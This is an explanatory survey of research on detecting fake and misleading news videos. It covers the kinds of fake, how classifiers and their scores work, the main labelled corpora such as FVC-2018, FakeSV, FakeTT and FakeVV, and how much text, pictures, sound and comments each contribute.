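# Detecting Fake and Misleading Videos by Combining Text, Pictures and Sound

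## What the task is and how its results are scored

Fake news video detection uses machine learning to judge whether a video posted as news tells a true or false story. The videos are mostly short clips from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Each post includes moving pictures, on-screen text, speech and other sound, and the uploader's title. Viewers' comments and the uploader's account page add more information. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, or signal, and a detector that combines several of them is multimodal. *CEVA* (2026), a paper on one of the newest detectors, traces the field from early checks of a video's source and metadata (upload details such as the description or the number of likes) to models that analyze the content itself.

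### What counts as fake

*FakeSV* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2022) defines a fake news video as one whose content and title together describe a piece of news that is verifiably false. The paper introduced a large collection of Chinese videos labelled real or fake for training and testing detectors. The definition considers content and title together because the footage may be genuine and only the title false. The annotators discarded videos that made no checkable claim, and they labelled a video real only after finding official news reports of the same story, so unsettled claims fall outside the task. Other papers use broader definitions. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) counts videos with "false or misleading information", which can include videos that mislead without a single false sentence.

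Under either wording, the label applies to the story a post conveys, so the same footage can be real in one post and fake in another. For example, a broadcaster may replay a hoax clip to refute it. Qi and colleagues put such debunking videos in a separate class.

Formally, a detector is a function. *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as a video, its title and a transcript made by speech-recognition software, and the output as 1 for fake or 0 for real. Inputs vary considerably between detectors. SV-FEND, built by Qi and colleagues, uses six: the title joined to the on-screen text, the sound, still frames, 16-frame clips that capture motion, the comments, and the uploader's description of the account. Some newer work requires more output, such as a written explanation or the exact words and seconds that contain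 the falsehood, but the real-or-fake label remains the common output.

Even six inputs can be too few to classify a video correctly. SV-FEND got one video wrong whose title announced an emergency by West Lake in Hangzhou, with police waiting for reinforcements. The police were there and the pictures were authentic, but the event was a drill. Qi and colleagues took the error as a sign that a detector can do little without information from outside the post.

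### Five kinds of fake video

Researchers had catalogued fakes like the police drill some years earlier. The Fake Video Corpus, which a Greek research team built with media experts for the European verification project InVID, sorts fakes into five kinds. *A Corpus of Debunked and Verified User-Generated Videos*, the paper on its 2018 edition, gives examples of most of them.

In staged videos, actors follow a script and the uploader passes the result off as a bystander's recording. One supposedly showed the street artist Banksy at work. *Verification of web videos through analysis of their online context*, a later book chapter by the same team (Papadopoulou, Zampoglou and colleagues), describes another, in which a Syrian boy appears to run through gunfire to save a girl. The Norwegian Lars Klevberg had filmed it in Malta.

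Out-of-context videos are genuine footage presented with a false time, place, person or event. One clip circulated as "Muslims destroying a Christmas tree in Italy", though nothing in it indicates that the men are Muslim. Other videos pass off old footage as new. After the 2016 bomb attack on Brussels airport, people shared a video as footage of the explosion, but it came from Domodedovo airport in Moscow in 2011.

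Edited videos have altered pictures or sound. Papadopoulou and colleagues cite a video of a tornado striking Cape Town, which a forger made from footage of a tornado in Texas. In a subtler example, an editor took the words "we need migration" from an interview with Guy Verhofstadt, a member of the European Parliament, and put them in a film with dramatic music and a voice-over condemning migration. The last kind is computer-generated imagery presented as real, such as a video in the corpus of a man taking a selfie with a tornado.

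These kinds overlap, and many fakes combine them. The Cape Town video, for example, is an edit that also misuses old footage. Yang and colleagues, working from videos that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated, sorted fakes by where the falsehood lies: in the title, the speech, the editing, generated pictures, or a title that the pictures contradict or fail to support. Annotators could choose more than one type, and over 60% of the samples had two.

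### Why forensic tools miss most of them

*Datasets for Online Multimedia Verification* (Papadopoulos, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes detecting tampered or fabricated content from detecting the misuse of authentic content, two research problems that outsiders tend to confuse. Media forensics deals with tampering by searching the pixels for traces of alteration, such as a patch that repeats elsewhere in the frame or a region with a different compression history. Face-swap detection, its best-known branch, looks for marks left by software that puts one person's face on another's body.

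These tools would find little in the examples above. The Banksy, Christmas tree and Moscow explosion clips contain only what a camera recorded. The Verhofstadt clip shows his real face and words, and misleads because of what the editor cut. The two tornado clips do contain manufactured pictures, but neither has a swapped face for a face-swap detector to find. Qi and colleagues observe that fake news videos typically contain real news footage in which someone has changed only some frames or the title, so cases that pixel analysis can't detect are common.

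Reposting makes faked footage harder to detect, because platforms recompress and rescale uploads, which tends to erase the faint traces of tampering. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors built to catch AI-manipulated video. The test used 10,000 clips, about 70% of them made or altered with current AI generators, and put every clip through simulated reposting on social media. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. WaveRep, one of the strongest, started with a 93% chance of scoring a random fake above a random real video, but within five rounds of recompression that chance fell close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Some detectors had already done worse on unfamiliar generators and subjects even before any recompression.

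Traces of editing are also poor evidence that a news video is false. Short-video apps offer text boxes and virtual backgrounds to everyone, and Qi and colleagues point out that both real and fake news videos show signs of editing. A fake news detector therefore has to check a post's claims against its pictures and sound, so it needs words, images and audio in a form that one program can compare.

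### How a classifier learns the label

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network uses to represent a word, a frame or a stretch of sound. Training on large quantities of text, pictures or audio sets these numbers and gives similar inputs similar lists. The lists for "hoax" and "fake" end up close together, as do those for two photographs of burning buildings, even if no pixel in one matches the other. The similarity of two inputs can therefore be calculated from their lists.

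*Misleading Metadata Detection on YouTube* (Palod, Patwari and colleagues, 2019) presents UCNet, a detector that works mainly from viewers' comments. UCNet uses a ready-made embedding table to turn each word of a comment into 300 numbers. A recurrent network, which reads the words in order while keeping a running summary, then condenses them into 300 numbers for the whole comment. UCNet gives each comment a weight between 0 and 1, based on which of 30 tell-tale phrases, such as "looks almost real", it contains. It multiplies each comment's numbers by its weight and averages the results across comments, which gives 300 numbers for the video. It appends a few plain features, such as the ratio of dislikes to likes, and two further layers of the network turn the combined list into two scores, one for "real" and one for "fake".

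A function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With $s_0$ as the score for real and $s_1$ as the score for fake,

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}}, \qquad p_0 = 1-p_1 .$$

Scores of 0 for real and 2 for fake give a probability of 0.88 that the video is fake.

At the start of training the network's internal settings, its weights, are largely arbitrary and so are its answers. Training consists of running labelled videos through the network and measuring the error with a formula called cross-entropy loss. SV-FEND and UCNet both use it:

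$$L = -\left[(1-y)\log p_0 + y\log p_1\right].$$

Here $y$ is the true label, 1 for fake and 0 for real, so one of the two terms always drops out, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the video above is fake, the loss is 0.13. If it is real, the loss is 2.13, because the network gave a high probability to the wrong label. An output of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.69 in either case. For each batch of videos, an optimisation procedure works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, then makes a small change in that direction.

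This procedure does not check whether a video is true, so the network can lower its loss with any feature that correlates with the label, even one that has no lasting connection with falsehood. If the network finds no useful feature, it minimizes the loss by giving every video the same probability, equal to the share of fakes in the training set. If that share is 58%, every video gets a probability of 0.58, and with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the detector labels them all fake.

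### How to read a score

A detector that does this can still post a respectable score. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is the share of videos that the detector labels correctly. Precision and recall look at one class at a time. For fakes, precision is the share of videos labelled fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of all fakes that the detector caught. A cautious detector can have high precision and poor recall, and a trigger-happy one the reverse. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean,

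$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

which stays near the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the F1 score for fakes and the F1 score for real videos, averaged with equal weight.

In 2017 the team that created the Fake Video Corpus published a detector that used viewers' comments and reported an F1 of 0.79. Palod and colleagues found from the code that this score covered only the fake class. When they re-ran the method, they got a macro-F1 of 0.36 because their copy of the classifier labelled almost every video fake.

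Palod and colleagues could retrieve only 98 fake and 72 real videos from the corpus because many had disappeared from YouTube. A detector that labels all 170 "fake" is right 98 times, an accuracy of 58%. Its precision on fakes is also 98/170, or 0.58, and its recall is 1 because it misses no fakes. Its F1 on fakes is therefore 2 × 0.58 × 1 / 1.58, or 0.73. Its F1 on real videos is 0 because it identifies none of them, so its macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is about 0.37.

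UCNet was trained on a separate set of videos and tested on the same 170. The counts in the right-hand column follow from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report for it.

| | Always "fake" | UCNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 98 | 98 | 63 |
| Real videos labelled fake, of 72 | 72 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| F1 on fakes | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| F1 on real videos | 0 | 0.74 |
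| Macro-F1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

A working detector and a system that labels every video fake differ by one point on fake-class F1, but the detector's macro-F1 is twice as high.

Palod and colleagues found from the code that the 79% figure described only one class. The detector labelled every video fake in their re-run, but it did not do so in the original team's published results, which gave a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.74. Labelling everything fake would have given a recall of 1. On the larger 2018 edition of the corpus, the same comment-based method was tested on the first YouTube upload of each story. It had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.53, so it missed nearly half of the fakes. Palod and colleagues do not explain why their re-run came out differently.

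Accuracy can be misleading when most clips belong to one class. In the test by Liu and colleagues, about 70% of clips are fake, so answering "fake" every time gives about 70% accuracy, and none of the 18 detectors beat that. One of them, FIRE, labeled every clip fake at its default setting, for a macro-F1 of 0.41. Balancing the classes removes much of this problem. Qi and colleagues' corpus has 1,827 fake and 1,827 real videos, and SV-FEND's accuracy and macro-F1 on it are almost identical, at 79.3% and 79.2%.

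Balanced test sets can also make precision misleading, because precision depends on how common fakes are. Palod and colleagues thought that fakes made up a very low percentage of the 100,000 or so YouTube videos they had collected. If the figure were 1% and UCNet performed as it did in the table, then out of 10,000 videos it would catch 64 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,240 of the 9,900 real ones. Its precision would fall from 0.88 in the test to about 0.05, meaning that about 19 of every 20 videos it flagged would be real. For this reason, Liu and colleagues also report how many fakes a detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of real videos.

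## Where the labelled videos come from

Fake videos are rare among ordinary uploads, which makes them hard to collect as well as hard to flag. An annotator who opened YouTube videos at random would mostly see genuine ones and would have to investigate every doubtful one. People who build a corpus, a collection of videos labelled real or fake, therefore usually start from stories that someone has already checked. Some then look for copies of a debunked video, or search a platform for everything posted about a debunked story. Others falsify genuine news themselves.

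### Growing a corpus from copies

For the Fake Video Corpus, the Greek team and InVID's media experts gathered 104 YouTube videos by hand in 2016 and 2017, 55 of them fake. By July 2017 they had 117 fake and 110 real videos. To find more, the team went through about 1,600 videos that people had submitted to its public video-checking tool between November 2017 and January 2018. It threw out professional footage and irrelevant clips and labelled the rest with the help of debunking sites such as Snopes. For real videos it relied mostly on reports from reputable news outlets. The resulting list had 380 videos, 200 fake and 180 real.

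People often re-upload such videos instead of linking to them, and they may add commentary, slow motion or new sound without naming the source. *A Corpus of Debunked and Verified User-Generated Videos* describes how the team searched for these near-duplicates. The team rewrote each video's title in a general form, so that "Video Tornado IRMA en Florida EEUU Video impactante" became "Tornado IRMA at Florida", and used Google Translate to put the general form into Russian, Arabic, French and German. They entered all six versions into the search boxes of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and pooled the results. A program that compares videos by their appearance then searched the pool for copies of the original, and a person removed the false matches.

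The search found 6,012 copies. Private Facebook users had posted 817 of them, and the team could not retrieve the details of those posts, which left 5,195. A later article by Papadopoulos and colleagues gives 5,193. Many copies do not repeat the original claim, so annotators sorted them by purpose. Among copies of the fakes, 2,716 repeated the falsehood, 339 expressed doubt, 87 debunked it, 46 were parodies and 74 contained the older, genuine footage used to make the fake. Of the 1,933 copies of real videos, 1,910 repeated the original claim. Adding the 380 originals to the copies that repeat their claims gives 2,916 fakes and 2,090 real videos, the figures that later papers quote for this edition, FVC-2018.

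Labelling the first 380 videos was the slowest part. After that, a single annotator could label each copy quickly because the team had already decided how to label its story. The YouTube copies took about 20 hours, or roughly 24 seconds each, and the Facebook copies took another 20 hours.

This method yields many labels for little work, but it adds no new stories. FVC-2018 has 5,006 usable videos about 380 stories, and each fake has more than 13 copies on average. On YouTube, the median copy of a fake appeared 62 days after the original, compared with one day for a real video, and some copies appeared about a decade later. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that the corpus probably leans towards viral videos, and that it contains only cases clear enough for someone to have confirmed or refuted them online.

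### Searching for every video about a debunked story

To build FakeSV, the Chinese corpus from which SV-FEND's scores come, Qi and colleagues first downloaded 99,970 debunking articles that Chinese fact-checking sites had published between January 2011 and January 2022. These sites include Tencent's Jiaozhen and the rumour-busting platform of the Cyberspace Administration of China, a government body. The team discarded articles without the word "video", then wrote text patterns to find stock phrases such as "It is rumored on the Internet that" and kept the claim that followed. They clustered claims with similar embeddings so that several articles about one rumour would count once. After some rewording, 854 claims remained, including "Cabbage is made of wax", "Clouds can predict earthquakes in advance" and a claim that Zhejiang Province had sent 100,000 ducks to Pakistan to eat locusts.

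The team searched for each claim on Douyin and Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video platform. Nine postgraduates then examined 11,603 videos shorter than five minutes. A search for a false story also turns up true reports and unrelated clips, so the annotators sorted the videos into fake, real, debunking and other. They labelled a video "fake" only if a debunking article refuted what it conveyed, either the article the query came from or another they found themselves. The "real" label required an official news report. The team dropped the "other" group, which contained clips that were not newsworthy or that nobody could verify.

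The paper's first two authors checked the labels and removed disputed videos. After sampling to balance the classes, they had 1,827 fake, 1,827 real and 1,884 debunking videos across 738 events. Each event is one news story, true or false, and all the videos that tell it.

The labels are fairly trustworthy because each is based on a published document. But the labelling rules also exclude from the corpus true stories that only bystanders reported and false stories that nobody refuted. The hardest cases for moderators in the first hours after an upload are often stories like these.

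Qi and colleagues compare their method with the main alternative, choosing a broad topic such as COVID-19 and having annotators judge every video from scratch. Those annotators must be able to weigh the evidence themselves, and the builders of two earlier health corpora, one of them on prostate cancer, hired experts to do it. With a debunking article, an annotator only needs to check whether the video repeats the story the article debunks. Qi and colleagues also argue that real videos about the same events as the fake ones make a harder and more useful test than unrelated real news.

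In practice, the two classes overlap less within events than that argument suggests. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to new events, describes the labels within events as highly imbalanced and tests this problem on events from FakeSV and FVC in which one label outnumbers the other by more than eight to one. In such events, a detector can usually predict the label just by recognising the story, which inflates scores if videos from the same event appear in both the training and test sets.

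Papers that use FakeSV give different sizes for it. Qi and colleagues' figures add up to 3,654 fake and real videos, but *FakingRecipe* (Bu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts 3,624, of which 1,810 are fake. *Mining the Social Fabric* (2025), which describes a detector that also uses social context, gives the same 3,624 and groups them under 614 events instead of 738. The event counts are compatible because the 738 also cover the 1,884 debunking videos, and events with only debunking videos drop out when a researcher keeps just the fake and real ones. Some of the same researchers worked on both FakeSV and *FakingRecipe*, so the lower video count probably comes from a cleaned or partly deleted copy of the corpus, not a miscount. The difference of 30 videos is under 1%, too small to matter much for a score, but 614 is the better figure for the number of stories in the data for a real-or-fake detector.

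Bu and colleagues used the same method to build an English dataset, FakeTT. They searched Snopes for reports from January 2018 to January 2024 with the keywords "video" and "TikTok", found 365 false stories, and used these as queries on TikTok. Eleven annotators reviewed the 8,982 resulting videos under FakeSV's labelling rules, with at least two people on each. When two annotators disagreed, the paper's first author consulted the fact-checks and decided. This produced 1,336 fake and 867 real videos. Keeping only those shorter than three minutes left 1,172 fake and 819 real ones, covering 286 of the 365 stories.

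### How far annotators agree

Agreement between annotators is the usual evidence that labels are sound. The plain percentage of matching labels flatters the annotators, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of videos on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. FakeSV's annotators reached 0.89. If they used their four labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.25, and a kappa of 0.89 would mean they agreed on about 92% of the videos.

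That figure comes from a pilot test before the main annotation began, so it measures how well the annotators understood the instructions, not how consistent the final labels are. FakeTT's kappa is also high, at 0.827.

Both teams labelled videos quickly. FakeSV's annotation took about 85 hours. If that is the total for all nine people, it comes to 26 seconds per video. FakeTT's eleven annotators needed about six hours each, or 66 hours in total. With two people on each of 8,982 videos, that is about 13 seconds per judgement, although the average video in the finished corpus is 48 seconds long. Many search results were presumably off topic and easy to reject, but annotators at this pace are matching a video to a known story and seldom examining what the footage shows. They could easily miss an extra false detail in a debunked story, or one wrong claim in a true story.

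The labels in VAVD (Volunteer Annotated Video Dataset), on which Palod and colleagues trained UCNet, come from volunteers rather than fact-checks. The researchers began with more than 100,000 YouTube videos from September 2013 to October 2016 and kept those with at least 10,000 views and 120 comments. They searched the comments for phrases such as "fake fake fake", then used the videos they found to pick more phrases for the next search. Three rounds of this left 4,284 candidates, of which they kept the 650 with more than 0.3 dislikes per like. Twenty volunteers marked the videos as "spam", "legitimate" or "not sure" in two rounds, and nobody saw the same video twice.

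437 of the 650 videos, or 67%, got the same label in both rounds. Chance would produce about 45% agreement, so kappa is about 0.4, less than half the value for FakeSV. Of the 158 videos marked as spam in the first round, only 70 got that label in the second. Another volunteer settled the disagreements where possible, which left 123 fake videos, 423 real ones and 104 "not sure".

VAVD's labels are therefore weaker, and the way its videos were chosen is also a problem. Palod and colleagues found candidates through comments that call a video fake, and UCNet looks for the same kind of phrase, so they considered it unfair to test on VAVD and used it only for training. The advantage of VAVD is that it doesn't depend on fact-checkers, so it can include fakes that no professional has written about.

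### Fakes made to order

Corpus builders who make the fakes themselves don't need volunteers or fact-checks. They usually start with a video from a news organisation, which they assume to be true. They use a language model or an editing program to change the title, the speech or the pictures, and label the altered version as fake. Changing only the title produces an out-of-context video.

FakeVV is by far the largest corpus of this kind. To build it, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Fact-R1*) collected about 120,000 videos published by BBC News, Guardian News, CNN and The New York Times between November 2006 and February 2025. They removed non-news items, videos over five minutes and repeated events, which left 100,000. For each video to be falsified, they usually looked for three others with similar pictures or titles. They gave all four to OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to replace one person,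 place, event or organisation in the title. Borrowing from similar stories keeps the false title plausible. For example, one politician's name might replace another's at a similar summit. The paper reports 102,000 forged samples, but this is almost certainly the total, because its comparison table lists 51,000 fake and 51,000 real videos and it elsewhere describes the corpus as half authentic.

FakeVV has several advantages over a collection of real-world fakes. Its builders know exactly which words are false, so they can check whether a detector's explanation names the right error. The footage also shows no sign of having been debunked. Zhang and colleagues point out that some fakes collected from the web bear a fact-checker's watermark or logo, and a detector can learn to look for that instead of judging the story. They also trained on videos from before 2025 and tested on 2,000 from 2025.

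In FakeVV, GPT-4o wrote the fake titles and human editors wrote the real ones, so there is a risk that a detector learns to tell the two styles apart. BERT, a language model given only the text, reached 60% accuracy on FakeVV, where guessing would give 50%, so wording alone reveals little about whether a title is fake.

*Official-NV* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from 2,500 English-language videos that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published from 2021 to 2024. GPT-4o rewrote their titles and speech transcripts in two ways, once keeping the meaning and once changing it. In one changed version, "China seeks to build world's largest national park system" became "China aims to dismantle extensive national park network". Other fakes keep the words but replace all the frames with those of the most similar other video. Each source video contributes two real and two fake versions,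 for 5,000 of each. At least half of the real class consists of GPT-4o paraphrases, so a detector cannot succeed by spotting GPT-4o's style. The dataset has limited variety, because its 10,000 entries come from 2,500 pieces of reporting by a single outlet.

The case for starting from professional news appears most fully in Wang, Qian and Li (2025), *FMNV*. They argue that fakes from ordinary users are crude, easy to recognise and little watched, while polished false stories from news organisations reach more people and do more harm. They collected 2,393 videos from 27 media outlets on YouTube and Twitter. Nearly all of these were true, so they altered 1,500 and left 893 as they were:

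- In 600 videos ERNIE 4.0, a Chinese language model, rewrote the title to contradict the footage, for example by moving a survey of students from London to New York.
- In 450 they split the video into shots, removed some at even intervals and joined up the rest.
- In 300 they replaced the narration with synthetic speech about something else on the same general topic.
- In 150 the model exaggerated the title until it defied common sense.

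FMNV thus contains no false story that a media outlet published, although such stories were the reason for building it. The 450 shortened videos are also a problem, because a news report with some shots missing can still tell a true story under an accurate title, and it would not be fake under FakeSV's definition. A detector that scores well on these videos may have learned to notice abrupt cuts, which are common in honest short videos too.

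More generally, Bu and colleagues think that artificial examples, such as the fakes in COVID-VTS, an earlier corpus of 10,000 Twitter videos, may miss the nuances of real ones. A person who fakes a news video chooses a story that people want to believe and picks footage, music and a title to suit it, which an automatic name swap does not do. Manufactured corpora are therefore most useful for practising how to check whether a title fits the footage, and they give little indication of how well a detector will handle what people really post.

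### Labels finer than real or fake

Some corpora record where a falsehood appears or why a video misleads. GroundLie360, by Yang and colleagues, has 1,049 fake and 995 real videos from 1,466 events that Snopes investigated, plus 588 originals, debunking videos and pieces of evidence. The real-or-fake label comes automatically from the Snopes rating. Annotators added the type of fake and marked its location: the false words in a title or transcript, the seconds of a misleading cut, or a box around the computer-generated part of the picture.

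Two people marked each video independently, and a third settled disagreements about the label or the type. Yang and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the part that both annotators marked by the part that either marked, so 1 means an exact match. Agreement was 0.98 for boxes, 0.84 for time spans and 0.74 for text. The lower figure for text is unsurprising, since careful readers can disagree about how many words of a sentence make it false. The falsehoods generally fill less than half of a video's running time, and most boxes cover less than a quarter of the frame.

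GroundLie360 covers many more stories than FVC-2018 but has far fewer copies of each, with about 1.4 videos per event. Its 2,044 videos are not much material for training a large model, especially one that has to learn six types of fake.

The VMH (Video Misleading Headline) dataset, from *Not all Fake News is Written* (Sung, Boyd-Graber and Hassan, 2023), labels whether a headline fits its video, regardless of whether the story is true. It covers 2,247 Facebook videos from 52 American media outlets, all from 2014 to 2016, and three paid crowd workers judged each one. Each worker first read the headline and decided whether it stated a fact, gave an opinion or asked a question. The worker then watched the video, rated whether it supported the headline and, if it did not, chose a reason from a list. For example, workers marked the headline "Clinton Says Trump 'Making Up Lies' About New FBI Review"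 as misleading because the video never mentions a new FBI review.

By majority vote, workers labelled 341 headlines misleading and 1,906 representative. All three workers agreed on only 159 of the misleading headlines, but on 1,436 of the representative ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two annotators, was 0.57 for the labels among workers who passed an accuracy test and 0.68 among a smaller group that a statistical model rated as trustworthy. For the reasons workers gave, alpha was 0.33 in the first group and 0.21 in the second, so workers who agreed that a headline was misleading often disagreed about how. The workers' politics did not seem to cause the disagreement, since Republicans and Democrats marked nearly the same share of headlines as misleading, 22.6% and 22.9%.

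VMH thus covers the exaggerations and omissions that a strict true-or-false corpus leaves out. Its labels are less consistent as a result, and some of the disagreement between annotators is probably due to real ambiguity that better instructions would not remove.

FakeVE, introduced in *Multimodal Fake News Video Explanation* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025), adds written explanations to all 1,500 fakes from FMNV and all 1,172 from FakeTT. Four annotators spent about 30 hours each explaining why the videos were false. They preferred short sentences that state a contradiction, often with "but" or "while", and their explanations average about 50 words. Agreement in a pilot test was 0.865 (kappa). Because the corpus contains no real videos, it can't train a system to tell fake videos from real ones, only to explain why a video is false. More than half of the explanations describe alterations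 that researchers made themselves, which are easier to explain than deceptions by strangers.

The table gives the number of fake videos first. For VMH, "fake" means a misleading headline.

| Corpus | Fake / real videos | Events | Dates | Language | Platform | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVC-2018 | 2,916 / 2,090 | 380 | 2006–2018 | Several | YouTube, Facebook, Twitter | Debunking sites and news reports |
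| VAVD | 123 / 423 | Not grouped | 2013–2016 | English | YouTube | Volunteers |
| FakeSV | 1,827 / 1,827, plus 1,884 debunking | 738 (614 with a fake or real video) | 2017–2022 | Chinese | Douyin, Kuaishou | Chinese fact-checks and official news |
| FakeTT | 1,172 / 819 | 286 | 2019–2024 | English | TikTok | Snopes and official news |
| GroundLie360 | 1,049 / 995 | 1,466 | 2016–2024 | Not stated | Eight platforms | Snopes ratings, annotators for details |
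| VMH | 341 / 1,906 | Not grouped | 2014–2016 | English | Facebook | Crowd workers |
| FMNV | 1,500 / 893 | 102 | About five years | English | YouTube, Twitter | Manufactured |
| Official-NV | 5,000 / 5,000 | 2,500 source videos | 2021–2024 | English | Xinhua | Manufactured |
| FakeVV | 51,000 / 51,000 | Not grouped | 2006–2025 | English | Four news outlets' channels | Manufactured |
| FakeVE | 2,672 / 0 | From FMNV and FakeTT | As in FMNV and FakeTT | English | TikTok, YouTube, Twitter | Existing labels, with written explanations |

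### Videos that vanish

Corpora of online videos shrink after publication because uploaders and platforms delete videos. Palod and colleagues tested UCNet on 170 videos, all they could still fetch of the 227 that the Fake Video Corpus had listed in January 2018. The missing videos included 38 of the 110 real ones (35%) and 19 of the 117 fakes (16%). Papadopoulos and colleagues checked the larger 2018 edition in September 2019 and found 21% of it offline. Bu and colleagues built FakeTT partly because many of the corpus's links were dead. They had also asked for an earlier TikTok corpus on COVID-19, which its creators had not released, but received no reply.

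As a result, two papers' scores on "FVC" may come from different videos with different shares of fakes. The earlier example of a detector that labels every video fake shows how much that share affects accuracy.

Researchers usually cannot share the videos themselves, because privacy rules and platforms' terms restrict what they may distribute. Qi and colleagues release FakeSV as a list of video identifiers and labels, and ask users to sign an agreement. They also provide precomputed embeddings of the frames, motion and sound. Others can use these to rerun older kinds of detector when the videos are no longer available, but the embeddings are of little use for newer models that need the footage itself.

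### The supply of fact-checks

Replacing lost videos takes new fact-checks, and few fact-checks lead to a usable video. Nearly 100,000 Chinese debunking articles from eleven years yielded 854 search queries, and six years of Snopes reports yielded 365 stories for FakeTT. FVC-2018 and GroundLie360 also draw on Snopes, so much of what detectors learn about false English-language videos depends on which stories Snopes chose to investigate.

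Funding for fact-checking has become less certain. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US programme of paying independent organisations to check posts. It would rely instead on Community Notes, which users write and rate. This may have little direct effect on the corpora described here, because Snopes had already left the programme in 2019 and FakeSV relies on Chinese sites. It matters more for anyone who wants to build a broader English corpus from several fact-checkers. A user's note can point to a false video, but FakeSV and FakeTT require a researched article to label a video "fake".

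The existing corpora cannot yet show any effect. The newest videos in FakeTT date from March 2024, and those in GroundLie360 are also from 2024. FakeVV is the only corpus in the table with videos from 2025, and GPT-4o wrote its false titles.

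## What text, pictures, sound and comments each reveal

A detector has to judge a video from the post itself, where the words, frames, sound, comments and account page each carry different evidence. FakeSV is the best dataset for comparing these signals because Qi and colleagues collected all of them for the same videos, described how fake and real posts differ on each, and trained classifiers on one signal at a time.

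### Each signal tested alone

The team divided the events into five groups, trained a classifier on the videos from four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. With this five-fold split, no event appears in both training and testing in the same round. The scores are averages over the five rounds, and guessing would give about 50%.

The middle column of the table gives the best result any classifier achieved using one signal alone. SV-FEND combines six inputs, and the last column shows how many points of accuracy it lost when the team removed each one.

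| Signal | Accuracy alone (%) | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Title and on-screen text | 76.8 | 3.9 |
| Still frames | 70.7 | 0.8 |
| Motion in 16-frame clips | 69.1 | 0.4 |
| Upload figures (likes, duration and others) | 68.0 | Not an input |
| Sound | 66.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments | 64.3 | 0.2 |
| Uploader's account description | Not tested alone | 0.6 |
| All six inputs of SV-FEND | 79.3 | – |

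Text is clearly the strongest signal, and adding five other inputs raises the score by only 2.5 points over text alone. Sound alone scores 17 points above guessing, yet removing it from SV-FEND barely affects the score. Both results can hold because the signals overlap. Testing a signal alone measures all the useful information it contains, while removing it measures only the part that the other signals lack.

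The small losses are also hard to tell from noise. SV-FEND's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.75 points across the five rounds, several times larger than the loss for any signal except text. Much of that variation is probably because some groups of events are harder than others. That would affect the full and reduced detectors alike, so a small loss could still be real, but the paper does not give the round-by-round differences needed to check. The loss for sound, 0.36 points, is about 13 of the 3,654 videos, and the loss for comments is about 8. Qi and colleagues conclude that every signal is useful. Their figures support that well for text, where the loss is about 144 videos, but only weakly for the other signals.

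### Words in the title and on the screen

SV-FEND passes a video's title and on-screen text, which Qi and colleagues call the transcript, to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. BERT gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. Most of the input is on-screen text, which is on average more than six times as long as the title.

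Fake videos in the FakeSV dataset have shorter titles than real ones, and more of them have no title. Their titles often use emotional and conversational words and the word "video". Titles of real videos use more journalistic phrases and deal more often with accidents and disasters. Titles of fake videos also contain more words that express liking, and those of real videos more words that express disgust, based on a dictionary that sorts 27,467 Chinese words by emotion.

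None of these differences makes a story false. A classifier that counts question marks, pronouns, clickbait phrases and similar features reached 70.2%, and BERT added less than seven points. BERT may have gained some knowledge of the world from its training, but here it mostly had to learn how false stories are worded. Such a classifier would miss a hoax written in the style of a news agency and could flag a clumsy but true post.

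Newer encoders keep more detail. *HyperClaim* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, an Alibaba model that encodes words and pictures with one network and represents each word as a list of 2,048 numbers. The detector keeps these lists separate instead of averaging them over a sentence, because a fake may depend on a single name or number. The same encoder processes the title, each comment, the speech transcript, the on-screen text and up to 16 frames.

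With text alone, HyperClaim scored 70.4% on FakeSV, below the 76.8% that BERT reached in 2022. This does not show that the older encoder is better, because HyperClaim was tested on the most recent 15% of the videos. But even on the latest 15%, BERT's reported score ranges from 65.4%, in a comparison that Wang and colleagues reprint from another paper, to 80.8% in *Mining the Social Fabric*. Differences in set-up can therefore move a single encoder's score by 15 points, so comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers.

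### What the pictures carry

SV-FEND analyses still frames with VGG19, an image network trained to name objects in photographs, and movement with C3D, a network trained on sports videos. Qi and colleagues chose to analyse both because a pasted-in region may have a different compression history from the rest of the frame, or may move in a way that does not match its surroundings.

The clearest visual difference they found was in picture quality. They scored frames with NIQE, a program that estimates how far a picture departs from the statistics of clean photographs without needing the original. Fake videos scored worse, and some were especially poor, probably because of reposting. The team also grouped cover images by similarity and found more repetition among the fakes. A real event tends to produce more varied footage because different witnesses film it.

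A frame without words seldom makes a claim, so 70% accuracy from frames alone must come largely from features that tend to accompany fake or real videos. These include blur from reposting and probably the polished look of professional news footage. A network trained only to name objects cannot detect that a video shows a different flood from the one in its title.

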